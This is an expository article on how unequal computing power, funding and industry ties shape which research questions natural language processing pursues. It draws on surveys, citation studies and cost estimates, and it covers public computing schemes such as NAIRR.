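# How concentrated resources shape the direction of research in natural language processing

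## The claim that a few well-resourced groups steer the field

Natural language processing (NLP) is the study of how computers handle human language. Its researchers build and examine programs that translate, summarise documents, answer questions, transcribe speech or work out the grammar of a sentence. Some want to make useful software, while others use computers to learn about language itself. The latter often prefer the older name, computational linguistics, though the two names cover largely the same people, conferences and journals.

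Some NLP researchers argue that money and computing power now have too much influence over what the field studies. They say the research that wins attention has become so expensive that a few companies and rich universities set the questions for everyone else, and that these groups have commercial and social reasons to keep the questions narrow. Judging this argument requires knowing how NLP papers get published and what changed when the field adopted large language models.

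### How NLP research gets published and judged

NLP researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do in other sciences. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the most important ones and keeps their papers in an open archive, the ACL Anthology. The official scope is wide. The call for papers for ACL's 2026 annual meeting, its main conference, lists more than thirty areas, from word structure and speech to financial applications and computer code. Researchers can submit surveys, position papers, new datasets and failed reproductions as well as new systems.

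Authors submit papers to ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service, where reviewers who do not know the authors' names score each paper for soundness, excitement (openly a matter of taste) and overall recommendation. Authors can then take the reviews to a conference, whose chairs decide whether to accept the paper. *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (ACL, 2026), the proceedings of that year's meeting, reports 12,148 submissions. The chairs accepted 2,296 (18.9%) for the main conference and another 2,163 (17.8%) for a companion volume called Findings.

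Submissions now outnumber reviewers, with 17,087 papers and 10,636 reviewers in ACL Rolling Review's May 2026 round. Under its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), which applies from October, each paper must come with a qualified reviewer or enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity. Authors who don't qualify can nominate someone else, but that person must vouch for the paper, which gives unknown authors a practical reason to know established ones.

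Much of what reviewers look at is a table of scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed test set, such as several thousand questions with known answers, together with a scoring rule. The best score so far is called the "state of the art". For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers. The senior ones remembered a small community that judged systems by how impressive their demonstrations looked. Benchmarks replaced that practice in the 1990s, after the release of the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked up. Some interviewees thought that shared scores had brought people together and exposed elegant methods that did not work. Others complained that a typical paper now has to improve the score by another two percent and earn the boldface that marks the best result in the table.

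The official guidelines support these complaints. They tell reviewers that a paper need not beat the state of the art, and that asking for a comparison with a company's closed model is reasonable only if the paper's claim depends on it. Reviewers do not always follow them. ACL's *Reviewing Advice* for the 2021 meeting acknowledged that some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that fell short of the state of the art.

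### From hand-written rules to large language models

NLP began in the late 1940s and early 1950s. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) credits the field's first use of statistics to Claude Shannon, who tried to predict the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. For a long time, however, most researchers wrote rules by hand. In the early 1970s, for example, a program called LUNAR answered questions about moon rocks from the Apollo 11 mission. Rule-based programs handled idiom, ambiguity and ordinary human variation poorly, but *Inaccessible Neural Language Models Could Reinvigorate Linguistic Nativism* (2023) describes them as fairly accessible to researchers with limited resources.

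During the 1980s and 1990s, the field moved from hand-written rules to statistics. An n-gram model, for instance, estimates how likely a word is by counting how often it follows the previous few words in a large body of text. After about 2010, neural networks became the dominant method. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them little by little until the function's outputs fit the examples. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the drawbacks of neural models are that they are hard to inspect and need large amounts of data and computing power, or "compute".

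The latest step was pre-training. Researchers used to train a new model for each task. Now one team trains a large model on a huge body of general text, typically by having it predict missing or upcoming words, and everyone else adapts it. They can train it briefly on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning, or write it an instruction, called a prompt. *LLMs4All* (2025) recounts that the success of Google's BERT model and its successors made fine-tuning the standard method. Prompting spread with the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT.

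Pre-training concentrates the expense in making the model. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) gave early figures for this expense. A decade earlier, a laptop or an ordinary server was enough to train most NLP models. Training the basic version of BERT took 64 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of this arithmetic) about 79 hours and cost $3,751 to $12,571 in rented computing time.

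"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" draws on the logs of an earlier project by the same researchers, a system for analysing sentence structure that had won a best-paper award. A single training run cost between $52 and $175. Developing the system took 4,789 runs over 172 days, and renting the hardware for them would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000. Most runs in a research project fail or only help to choose the next run, so developing a model costs far more than training the finished version. A group that can afford to reproduce a published model may therefore be unable to afford to develop a new one.

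Strubell and colleagues saw three harms in leaving this style of research to industry laboratories. It stifles creativity, because people with good ideas but no hardware have to work on other problems. It feeds a "rich get richer" cycle, in which successful groups attract more funding and become more successful. And the high upfront cost of building a computing facility pushes poorer groups into renting from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The researchers proposed a shared academic computing centre funded by government. They calculated that buying the hardware for their own project would have cost about $145,000 plus electricity, roughly half the on-demand rental price, and the machines could have been reused for the next project.

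### The argument in five steps

All three of those harms fall on people who lack compute. A broader argument also has to say something about the people who have it, and what they do with their position. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2024), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, make that argument. Their general target is the field's devotion to benchmark tables, which they also attack as poor science and as a waste of energy. The part about power and money comes down to five steps:

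1. The results that the field admires most require costly experiments, and the cost is climbing at an extraordinary rate.
2. Few institutions can pay. Training a large model now costs about as much as a university near the top of the American budget table spends on research in a year, and smaller institutions fall out of the running.
3. The few that remain get to decide which questions and methods count. Colleagues praise their work partly because of where it comes from. They end up choosing both the datasets that others tackle and the models that others adopt.
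4. These few are socially narrow and tied to profit. Rich universities are unevenly spread across the world and unequally open to people of different backgrounds, and most benchmarks cover only a tiny fraction of the world's languages. Technology companies, which have outgrown even the richest universities, value performance because it sells.
5. Those on top avoid straying for fear of losing their status. Anyone who opts out of the race for scores gives up publications, citations and job prospects, and a department that turns to niche topics risks an obscurity that outsiders mistake for incompetence. The field ends up with "a single dish, served in microvariations by a handful of cooks".

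Claims about cost are easy to check, but it is much harder to show that groups with expensive equipment direct other people's research. A small department that cannot train large models could still study the word structure of Finnish and ignore the groups that can. It is drawn into competing with them only if acceptances, jobs and grants go mainly to those with the best benchmark scores. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis believe that they do, and describe experimental superiority as a condition of publication. The written rules of reviewing contradict this, so the disagreement is about how reviewers behave in practice. The organisers' complaint of 2021 suggests that at least some behave as the critics describe.

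The profit motive is also in some tension with the fear of straying. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis portray companies as hungry for publicity stunts and "wow" factors, which does not suggest timidity. They seem to think that companies seek this publicity by spending ever more on the same approach, which would reconcile the two. But a company competing with its rivals might equally gamble on a new approach, and nothing in the five steps rules that out.

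Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis call their paper, which appeared at a 2025 workshop on language models for underserved communities, "first and foremost an opinion piece" and regard its open subjectivity as a strength. They list three measurements they wanted to make but could not. The first would have compared each paper's computing cost with its citations, to find out whether the most influential papers are simply the most expensive. The second would have tracked topics and methods over a long period, to see whether their range has narrowed. The third would have mapped who cites whom against the wealth of countries. The lack of the topic analysis weakens their case most, because powerful groups cannot have narrowed the field if the range of research has not shrunk.

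### What NLP researchers believe

Many people in the field share at least part of this worry. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022. It asked researchers to agree or disagree, strongly or weakly, with contested statements and offered no neutral option. Of those who took a side, 74% agreed that "Private firms have too much influence in guiding the trajectory of the field." On another statement, 82% agreed that the most widely cited papers of the next ten years were more likely to come from industry than from academia.

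The sample was small and lopsided. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 were in the target group of researchers with at least two recent papers at ACL venues, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL's members, while researchers in China made up 3% of respondents but 9% of members. More than a third had heard of the survey through Twitter, and 73% worked or studied at universities. The high share of academics matters because 82% of them thought that firms had too much influence, compared with 58% of industry researchers. But since most industry respondents agreed too, the imbalance cannot have created the majority. Self-selection is harder to dismiss, because people annoyed about the state of the field may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

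Even with a perfect sample, the survey would have measured only opinion. A respondent who agrees that firms have too much influence may be drawing on years of observation or on conference gossip, and Michael and colleagues call their results descriptive. The statement also covers only part of the argument above, because it concerns private firms, not rich universities. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis also blame those universities for shutting others out, though they consider the companies the greater threat.

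In the same survey, 72% of respondents said that the field focuses too much on scaling up models, and 88% said that it focuses too much on optimising benchmark scores. People who worried about private influence also tended to worry about scale. The correlation between these two answers was 0.43 (1 would be a perfect match), the strongest between any two questions from different parts of the survey. A large majority of these researchers therefore disliked where they saw their field heading, as one would expect if others were steering it.

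The field could look steered even if nobody were steering it. Michael and colleagues asked survey respondents to guess their colleagues' answers. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but the average guess was 47%. Michael and colleagues point out that early-career researchers may avoid a topic they consider important because they think the community does not value it. If enough people do this, a field can drift towards work that most of its members think is overrated, because each wrongly believes that the others value it. Money may still be behind the misperception if well-funded projects are the most visible. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

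### Three meanings of "influence"

Respondents expected industry to receive the most citations but still thought it had too much influence. Michael and colleagues infer that many researchers do not consider citations a good measure of value. People in this debate use "influence" in several senses, and can easily mistake evidence of one kind of influence for evidence of another.

In its narrowest sense, influence means being cited. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis measure it this way, and find that 19 organisations account for about a third of citations to ACL conference papers over ten years. They acknowledge that the count is imperfect because it uses the employer shown on an author's Google Scholar profile when the data were collected, so a company may get credit for papers a researcher wrote earlier at a university. Linking citations to resources requires knowing the resources behind each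 paper and comparing papers of the same year, venue and topic, since expensive work may cluster in fashionable areas. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, have since made a comparison of this kind using the hardware that papers report, and found computing power far more concentrated than citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) uses funding instead of hardware in the same kind of comparison, covering ten AI conferences.

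A group that supplies the tools other researchers use has a stronger kind of influence than one whose work is only cited. Gururaja and colleagues found that in 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology cited BERT, though they note that not all of these papers used the model. Those that did inherited choices Google's researchers had made about its training data and design, which users could not easily undo. One interviewee, who worked on large models in industry, compared the situation to particle physics, where there is only one Large Hadron Collider. Citation counts are a poor guide to this dependence because researchers also cite work out of courtesy or to criticize it. Better evidence would be a record of which models researchers ran, what they could not change or inspect, and whether they dropped or reshaped a question because the available tool did not suit it.

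The five-step argument depends on a still stronger claim, that resources determine what the field studies. An organisation can steer research in this way without being cited or supplying software. Some researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues remembered the American defence research agency DARPA as a patient funder of wild ideas until about 2001, when a new director began to insist on yearly measurements. If they remember correctly, the agency's new funding criteria changed what people worked on.

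*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), a study of a different field, shows how one might begin to test for this. It starts from an estimate that 49% of the published work it covers has ties to industry. If companies had no preference among topics, each topic should show roughly that share. Instead, industry ties were unusually common in research on how misinformation gets shared and sparse in research on how the platforms themselves work, where findings are more likely to embarrass the companies.

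The same comparison is possible in NLP, but on its own it would show only that researchers with industry ties study different things from those without. Companies may fund or hire people who already worked on the topics they favour. The claim that resources steer the whole field is about everyone else, so a test has to follow researchers with no tie to the company or agency in question. It would be evidence of steering if these researchers changed topics after a grant programme opened, or after a powerful model became free to use or went behind a paywall, while similar researchers unaffected by the event carried on as before.

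## How unequal computing power limits what can be studied

When the experiments that researchers admire become expensive, the people who can afford them influence everyone else's research, even without trying to. A researcher with a good question estimates how long the experiment would take on the available machines, finds that it would run past the end of the doctoral student's degree, and chooses another question. Anyone can make this estimate, and it gives a fair idea of which kinds of question are abandoned for lack of computing power.

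### From a compute budget to a research question

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

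A model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards. Training one on 2 trillion tokens takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations.

Suppose a university group has four A100s, which are Nvidia GPUs for data centres. Each can in theory perform 312 trillion operations per second (312 TFLOP/s), but the chips spend much of their time moving data and waiting for one another, so 40% of the peak is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, the four together perform about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the run takes 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 5.3 years.

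A group that tunes its software well can beat this estimate. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed a few training steps of several published models on the kind of hardware that universities own, then used those timings to estimate how long full training would take. With the best settings they could find, four A100s would train Pythia-6.9B, an open model of almost the same size, in 170 days. That run covers only about 300 billion tokens, though, and at the same pace 2 trillion would take a little over three years.

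By contrast, the Kempner Institute at Harvard, a rich university, has roughly 1,100 GPUs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). If these were all A100s running at 40% of their peak, they would finish the 5.3-year job in about a week.

One training run rarely settles a scientific question. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same recipe can end with different scores, and a careful researcher repeats each run. Many questions also call for an ablation, in which the researcher removes one component of a system, trains it again and sees what gets worse. A group that wants to know which of five components matter might train the full model and five reduced versions three times each, for a total of 18 runs. The table applies this plan to the Pythia models, using the run times from Khandelwal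 and colleagues for four A100s.

| Parameters | One run | Eighteen runs |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 days | 54 days |
| 410 million | 12 days | 7 months |
| 1 billion | 18 days | 11 months |
| 2.8 billion | 71 days | 3.5 years |
| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 8.4 years |

A group with four GPUs can run a proper ablation on a model of a few hundred million parameters and hope that the findings carry over to larger models. But it cannot use that experiment to study an ability that only larger models have.

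Limited computing power also makes it hard to check other people's explanations, because a sceptic may have to repeat the original training with one thing changed. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example from computer vision. Researchers at first credited the success of CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text, to its training objective. About three years later, controlled experiments showed that the objective had contributed less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that in the meantime the field had exploited one recipe when it might have explored others. Cheaper computing might have brought the correction sooner.

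Researchers with small budgets can still study many other questions. According to *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), one consumer GPU can fine-tune a large version of RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, to 85% accuracy on a standard language test in about seven minutes. Researchers can also annotate texts, design benchmarks or probe models with little equipment, provided that somebody else has made the models. A small budget mainly rules out research on how training works, such as how the choice of data or design gives a large model its abilities.

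### Training costs and university budgets

Khandelwal and colleagues found that reserving eight A100s from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. At that rate, the 7-billion-parameter run would cost roughly $350,000 and the 18-run ablation about $6.2 million.

In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) examined what 146 American research-intensive universities spent on computing research in the 2024 financial year. The median was $6.1 million in states that qualify for EPSCoR, a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme for places that win little federal research money, and $14.9 million elsewhere. A single ablation study of a fairly small language model would use up a typical EPSCoR university's computing research money for a year.

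The gap between departments has also grown. Allen and Taufer cite an annual survey of departments that grant computing doctorates. Among the 57 with comparable data, spending at the 90th percentile rose in the latest year from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed.

Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis draw a more dramatic comparison, between the cost of the largest models and the research budgets of whole universities. In 2022, an American university whose yearly research budget matched the cost of one such model was in the top 15% and had about a hundred times the median budget. A whole university's budget includes medicine and agriculture, so a computing department has far less to spend than the comparison implies. But few scientific questions require a university to build a rival to ChatGPT. The comparison is good evidence that universities cannot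 compete in making the largest models, but the $350,000 run is more informative about ordinary research.

### Who gained and lost after 2012

If these costs keep people out, poorer institutions should have lost ground as expensive hardware became important. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, looked for this effect in 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences covered AI, including the major NLP conferences ACL and EMNLP. The other 47 covered areas such as algorithms, software engineering and mobile computing.

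Ahmed and Wahed took 2012 as the turning point. That year, a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs. The result surprised many specialists. AI researchers soon adopted the method and the hardware, while most other computer scientists kept working as before.

Companies might have published more at AI conferences after 2012 even without the rise of deep learning (the name for this style of neural network research), so a before-and-after comparison could not isolate its effect. Ahmed and Wahed therefore used a synthetic control. For each AI conference, they built a weighted mixture of non-AI conferences that closely follows the real conference up to 2012. The mixture's later course estimates what would have happened without the rise of deep learning, and the gap between the mixture and the real conference is the estimated effect.

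By this estimate, 46 of the world's largest technology companies published about 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have. Universities in the world's top 50 gained about 40. Those ranked 51 to 200 showed no clear change. Those ranked 201 to 300 published about 14 fewer papers, and those ranked 301 to 500 published about 6 fewer, a quarter of their average output. Much of the gain at the top came from collaboration. Papers companies wrote with top-50 universities rose by 26 per conference, compared with 4 for papers they wrote with universities ranked 301 to 500.

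A paper with authors from Google and Stanford counts for both groups here, so the two gains overlap. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, companies and top universities still gained, and even universities ranked 51 to 200 now seemed to lose. They also ran the analysis on software engineering conferences and with a false starting date of 2009. Neither test showed an effect, as expected if the method works.

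The universities that Ahmed and Wahed describe as "crowded out" did not necessarily publish less than before. AI conferences were growing fast, so a university could publish more papers and still fall short of its synthetic counterpart. It is also hard to separate the effect of compute from that of other resources that deep learning made valuable. Companies had private data and could offer enormous salaries, and a mid-ranked university that lost two professors to Google would show the same decline as one that lacked GPUs. Ahmed and Wahed's analysis of the papers' wording found that large technology companies published more on deep learning than either elite or ordinary universities did, but both compute and hiring could explain this.

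### Academics in compute-heavy topics

Ahmed and Wahed counted who published, which is only indirect evidence of what people study. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) looked at topics more directly in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. They counted terms such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "distributed computing" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, published from 2012 to 2021. They then compared the counts for each subfield with the share of its papers written only by academics.

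Subfields with more compute terms had a smaller academic-only share, with a best-fit slope of −0.122. Overall, a 10% increase in compute terms went with a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share. The fall was steeper in language research, at 2.43% for NLP and 2.76% for language modelling.

Keyword counts can cover a million papers, including those that give few details of their equipment, but they are a crude measure. "Large-scale" can describe a dataset that took months of human labour and no GPUs, and an abstract that mentions needing only one GPU is counted as compute-heavy. Such errors probably obscure the pattern more than they create it. The possibility that company researchers like to mention scale is harder to dismiss. Besiroglu and colleagues found that compute terms increased by 33.0% in industry abstracts and by 17.8% in academic ones, which could reflect greater use of computing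 or more promotion of it. Counting the hardware that papers report, as Chen and colleagues later did for NLP, avoids this problem but leaves out papers that report none.

Even a perfect measure of compute would not establish the direction of causation. Academics may have left these topics because they could not afford the computing power, or companies may have moved in because the topics were profitable and added their own computing power. The share of academic-only papers also falls whenever a professor takes on a co-author from a company, even if the professor is still working on the same topic.

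Besiroglu and colleagues examined the hardware used for 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Groups with industry authors reported equipment that was, on average, five times as powerful as that of other groups. Some industry teams had no better equipment than a typical academic team, while about 30% had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team.

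Both studies use data from before ChatGPT, and the imbalance in who makes leading models has become more extreme since. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, academic laboratories made about 65% of the most compute-intensive notable models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models of all sizes. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), including 42 from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, while academia made one.

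The research group Epoch AI compiles the list by hand, choosing models for reasons such as a record score, many citations or historical importance. A small model built to test an idea about grammar would be unlikely to qualify. Academics have therefore almost stopped making prominent models, but they have not necessarily stopped doing research. They have also lost some ability to check the results, even when they have enough GPUs, because the developers of 80 of the 95 models did not release the training code.

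### How much equipment academics have

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024, most of them PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. The better equipped could keep four for weeks, or use 8 to 16 for days. 85% had no budget for renting from a cloud company. Most used their GPUs to fine-tune or run existing models or to train small ones, and only 17% pre-trained any models with fewer than a billion parameters. Most wanted to run experiments that needed more computing power than they had.

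The survey had a weak sample of fifty volunteers, recruited by word of mouth and through social media. But Allen and Taufer were still relying on it in November 2026, so there may be little evidence that is both newer and better.

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* reports on a larger survey of 312 NLP researchers in universities and companies, of whom about 62% had fewer than eight GPUs. The responses gave no evidence that industry researchers had significantly more computing power than academics. Both this result and the fivefold gap at NeurIPS can be true if a minority of industry teams has enormous resources and the rest have about as much as academics.

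The type of chip matters as well as the number. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) compared institutions' equipment with their output of papers on large general-purpose models. Output was consistently related to processing speed, especially in industry, but not to the number of GPUs. Users also seem to prefer newer chips. On Bede, a GPU system shared by universities in northern England, demand for the newest chips exceeds supply while older ones are partly idle, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026).

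### Whether compute is the main constraint

Criticism of unequal computing power assumes that researchers want more compute than they have. For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States about this in the spring and summer of 2022. About two thirds were academics. The answers differed from what critics would expect.

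Ninety per cent of respondents said specialised knowledge or talent was very or extremely important to the success of the project of theirs that had contributed most to their field, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people, and only about a fifth would first buy computing power. They had also abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or staff than because they lacked compute. As in the NLP survey, academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as industry researchers, though possibly on cheaper chips.

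Over the two years before the survey, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, while 43% had never turned one down for that reason. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their compute needs had grown faster than their access. The most worried respondents were academics who already used a lot of compute.

These answers are weaker evidence against the critics than they look, because people rarely report giving up what they never considered. Someone who stopped thinking about training language models in 2019 does not reject such a project again every year. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may choose topics according to the computing they need. One respondent reported deliberately choosing projects that a lack of resources would not block, and added that there were "several lifetimes worth of projects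 in these areas." This researcher didn't seem to feel deprived, even though compute had affected their choice of topic.

The survey closed months before the release of ChatGPT, and respondents expected compute to matter less in the following decade than in the previous one. AI companies evidently expected otherwise, as the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI.

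By contrast, the more recent *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) reports on an NSF workshop of AI and computing infrastructure experts in May 2024. The participants agreed that available resources shape which experimental topics academics pursue, and that many academics have resigned themselves to studying whatever is feasible. The participants had met to plan a national computing resource, so they were likely to think one was needed. But they also observed that much of the innovative work in universities needs only small or medium amounts of computing, which does not obviously help the case for more.

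Limited computing power can make researchers more inventive. The developers of Pythia-1B trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found a way to repeat the training on four GPUs in 18 days, reducing the total from 192 GPU-days to 72. With ordinary settings, the same four GPUs would have needed 41 days. Others have trained a version of BERT in 24 hours on eight GPUs. Allen and Taufer likewise credit academics with responding to tight budgets by developing ideas that later worked at a larger scale.

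Efficient methods help most with older questions, because a laboratory with thousands of GPUs can use the same methods to train a bigger model. The gap between rich and poor laboratories therefore may not shrink. Models cited as efficiency successes can also be large. Stanford HAI notes that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. But it still has more than four times as many parameters as the model that would take four A100s five years to train. Critics say that limited computing power makes researchers change topic, and those who turn to efficiency because they cannot afford anything else have done so.

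### Do richer teams study different topics?

*Tracing Research Inequality in NLP* (Liang and Yu, 2025) used titles and abstracts to sort ACL Anthology papers from 2010 to 2022 into 19 topics, and classed the top 10% of institutions as high-resource. Teams with at least one author from a high-resource institution published more on topics that were gaining popularity, such as language models and text generation. Other teams published relatively more on declining topics, such as machine translation and the analysis of sentence structure.

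Liang and Yu's measure of resources is the weak point of their study. They had research spending data only for American universities, so they trained a program to predict spending from publication records and applied it to all institutions. On universities it had not seen, the program explained about 41% of the variation in spending, and its predictions depended heavily on numbers of papers and citations. "High-resource" therefore partly means "productive and often cited", and it would not be surprising if productive institutions took up fashionable topics quickly.

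Liang and Yu found the difference in papers from 2016, two years before BERT, as well as in papers from 2018 and 2020. The cost of large pre-trained models therefore cannot have created the difference, though it may have helped sustain it.

### Public computing as a test

Giving computing time to researchers who lack it would be a better test of whether compute limits what they study than comparing rich and poor teams. If lack of compute was keeping them from certain questions, some of them should then take those questions up. Governments have begun to do something like this, as Strubell and colleagues urged in 2019.

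The United States launched a pilot of its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot connects researchers with computing, data and models from federal agencies and companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. It was due to end in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming permanent. NSF, which leads the effort, counts more than 800 research projects so far, while Allen and Taufer count about 900 research teams and educators.

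In September 2026 NSF set up an operations centre for NAIRR under the San Diego Supercomputer Center, with $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026), writing for the San Diego centre. The money covers running and coordinating the resource but not research or new infrastructure, so it will not buy any GPUs (terms summarised in Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). Earlier proposals for NAIRR had asked for $2.25 billion. Congress had not yet authorised the full-scale version when NSF invited bids for the centre in 2025 (FedScoop, *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*).

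Even when computing time is offered to everyone, its use can be concentrated at research-intensive universities. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at "R1" universities, the official American category for the most research-intensive universities, made up about 71% of the users of NSF's national computing systems and used about three quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer, who report these figures, interpret them as a sign that access remains concentrated. But the figures predate the NAIRR pilot, and R1 universities also employ many of the people who do this kind of research, so some concentration is expected.

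Participants in Gil and Jha's workshop suggested why smaller institutions might not use the national systems. Some researchers have never heard of the systems. Others don't want to spend weeks learning to use them, or cannot risk waiting in a queue just before a conference deadline. Applicants must also describe in advance what they will do and what they expect to find, which is difficult for exploratory work. Gelles and colleagues add that heavy users of compute are the most likely to want more of it, so a public scheme could widen the gap.

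Britain's AI Research Resource began with £250 million and two supercomputers, in Cambridge and Bristol. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an official evaluation that found 414 projects from 43 universities. The machines could meet demand during the period it covered, but they already showed signs of strain as more users arrived. The government has promised more than £1 billion to make the system twenty times larger by 2030. Elsewhere, demand already exceeds supply. *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Australian academics are turning to private facilities that may not suit their work.

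Switzerland and China have gone further in some respects. Khandelwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that a Swiss initiative would provide 10,000 advanced GPUs for its universities. In China, government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence give researchers unusually generous funding and compute for training large models. Besiroglu and colleagues note that Chinese research organisations made a notable share of the large models from outside industry, and suggest that the compute divide may be narrower there. This fits the idea that researchers outside companies will train large models when given the means.

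These figures don't show whether the people who received computing time changed their topics. NSF counts projects and participants, so a researcher who used free GPUs to start training language models from scratch would count the same as one who used them to finish an old project sooner. The British evaluation, as Salmon describes it, also asked users for their views, and about two fifths said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. A related report found that mentions of AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, but it covered academic publications in general, so the growth cannot be attributed to the supercomputers.

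A better test would compare what applicants published before and after they narrowly won or narrowly missed an allocation. Cuts in access could also provide evidence. When the funding for Bede ran out in July 2026, six of its eight member universities agreed to keep it running for their own researchers, and outside users lost their allocation. If some of those users had been training models and now move to questions that need less compute, while similar researchers at the six universities keep training models, that would be modest but direct evidence that compute determines what people study.

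## How funding, internships and jobs tie researchers to companies and agencies

Computing power limits what researchers can do. Money can also change what they want to do or think is prudent. A professor may write a proposal around a company's interests, a doctoral student may spend a summer on a company's product, or a laboratory may move its staff to another project. But a company or agency may have picked someone who was already working on the question, so evidence of influence has to show that the researcher changed topics, not just that they were paid.

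### How common company ties are

For *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) searched 78,187 ACL Anthology papers from 1965 to 2022 for authors who worked at the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange. The share of papers with at least one such author rose from 1.5% in 1995 to 5% in 2017, then to 14% in 2022. Microsoft had the most authors over the whole period, while Baidu, Meta and Salesforce accounted for much of the recent growth.

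Authors list their employers on a paper but rarely say who funded their earlier work. So Abdalla and colleagues picked one author at random from each paper at ACL's 2022 meeting and looked for CVs and personal web pages. Of the resulting 681 people, 30% worked for a company. Among professors with information online, 66% had received a grant or award from a company at some point. The figure was 72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe. Among students, 74% had won a company scholarship or done a company internship. Google's parent, Alphabet, gave 18% of the grants the researchers traced, and IBM gave 11%.

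These percentages measure contact with companies, not dependence on them. A professor who won one small award ten years ago counts the same as one whose whole group is funded by companies. The figures also rely on what people choose to put online. When another reader rechecked 20 of the authors, the two readers agreed 85% of the time on whether someone had a company grant and 71% of the time on internships. When they disagreed, usually one had found something the other missed, so some ties probably went uncounted.

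The archive search missed companies that were not publicly traded, including Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Adding OpenAI might not raise the 14% by much because it seldom publishes at these conferences, but for the same reason, a count of papers is a poor guide to its influence. Abdalla and colleagues also did not count gifts to whole departments, conference sponsorship, or government and military money.

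Other counts for about the same period differ widely, partly because the Anthology includes many small workshops while companies concentrate on the main conferences, and partly because some counts include companies of every size. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?*, which summarises a 2023 *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson, puts the industry share at ten leading AI conferences at 38% in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. In a sample of papers from EMNLP 2022, the share was 44%. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* uses a much narrower measure, counting only papers that thank a company for money. This can miss company-funded papers, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge funding and a company's own employees may see no reason to.

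| Source | Criterion | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and colleagues | Author at a large listed technology company | Whole ACL Anthology, 2022 | 14% |
| Abdalla and colleagues | Same | ACL meetings, 2019–2021 | 20% |
| Abdalla and colleagues | Same | EMNLP meetings, 2019–2021 | about 25% |
| Brookings | Author in industry | Ten leading AI conferences, 2020 | 38% |
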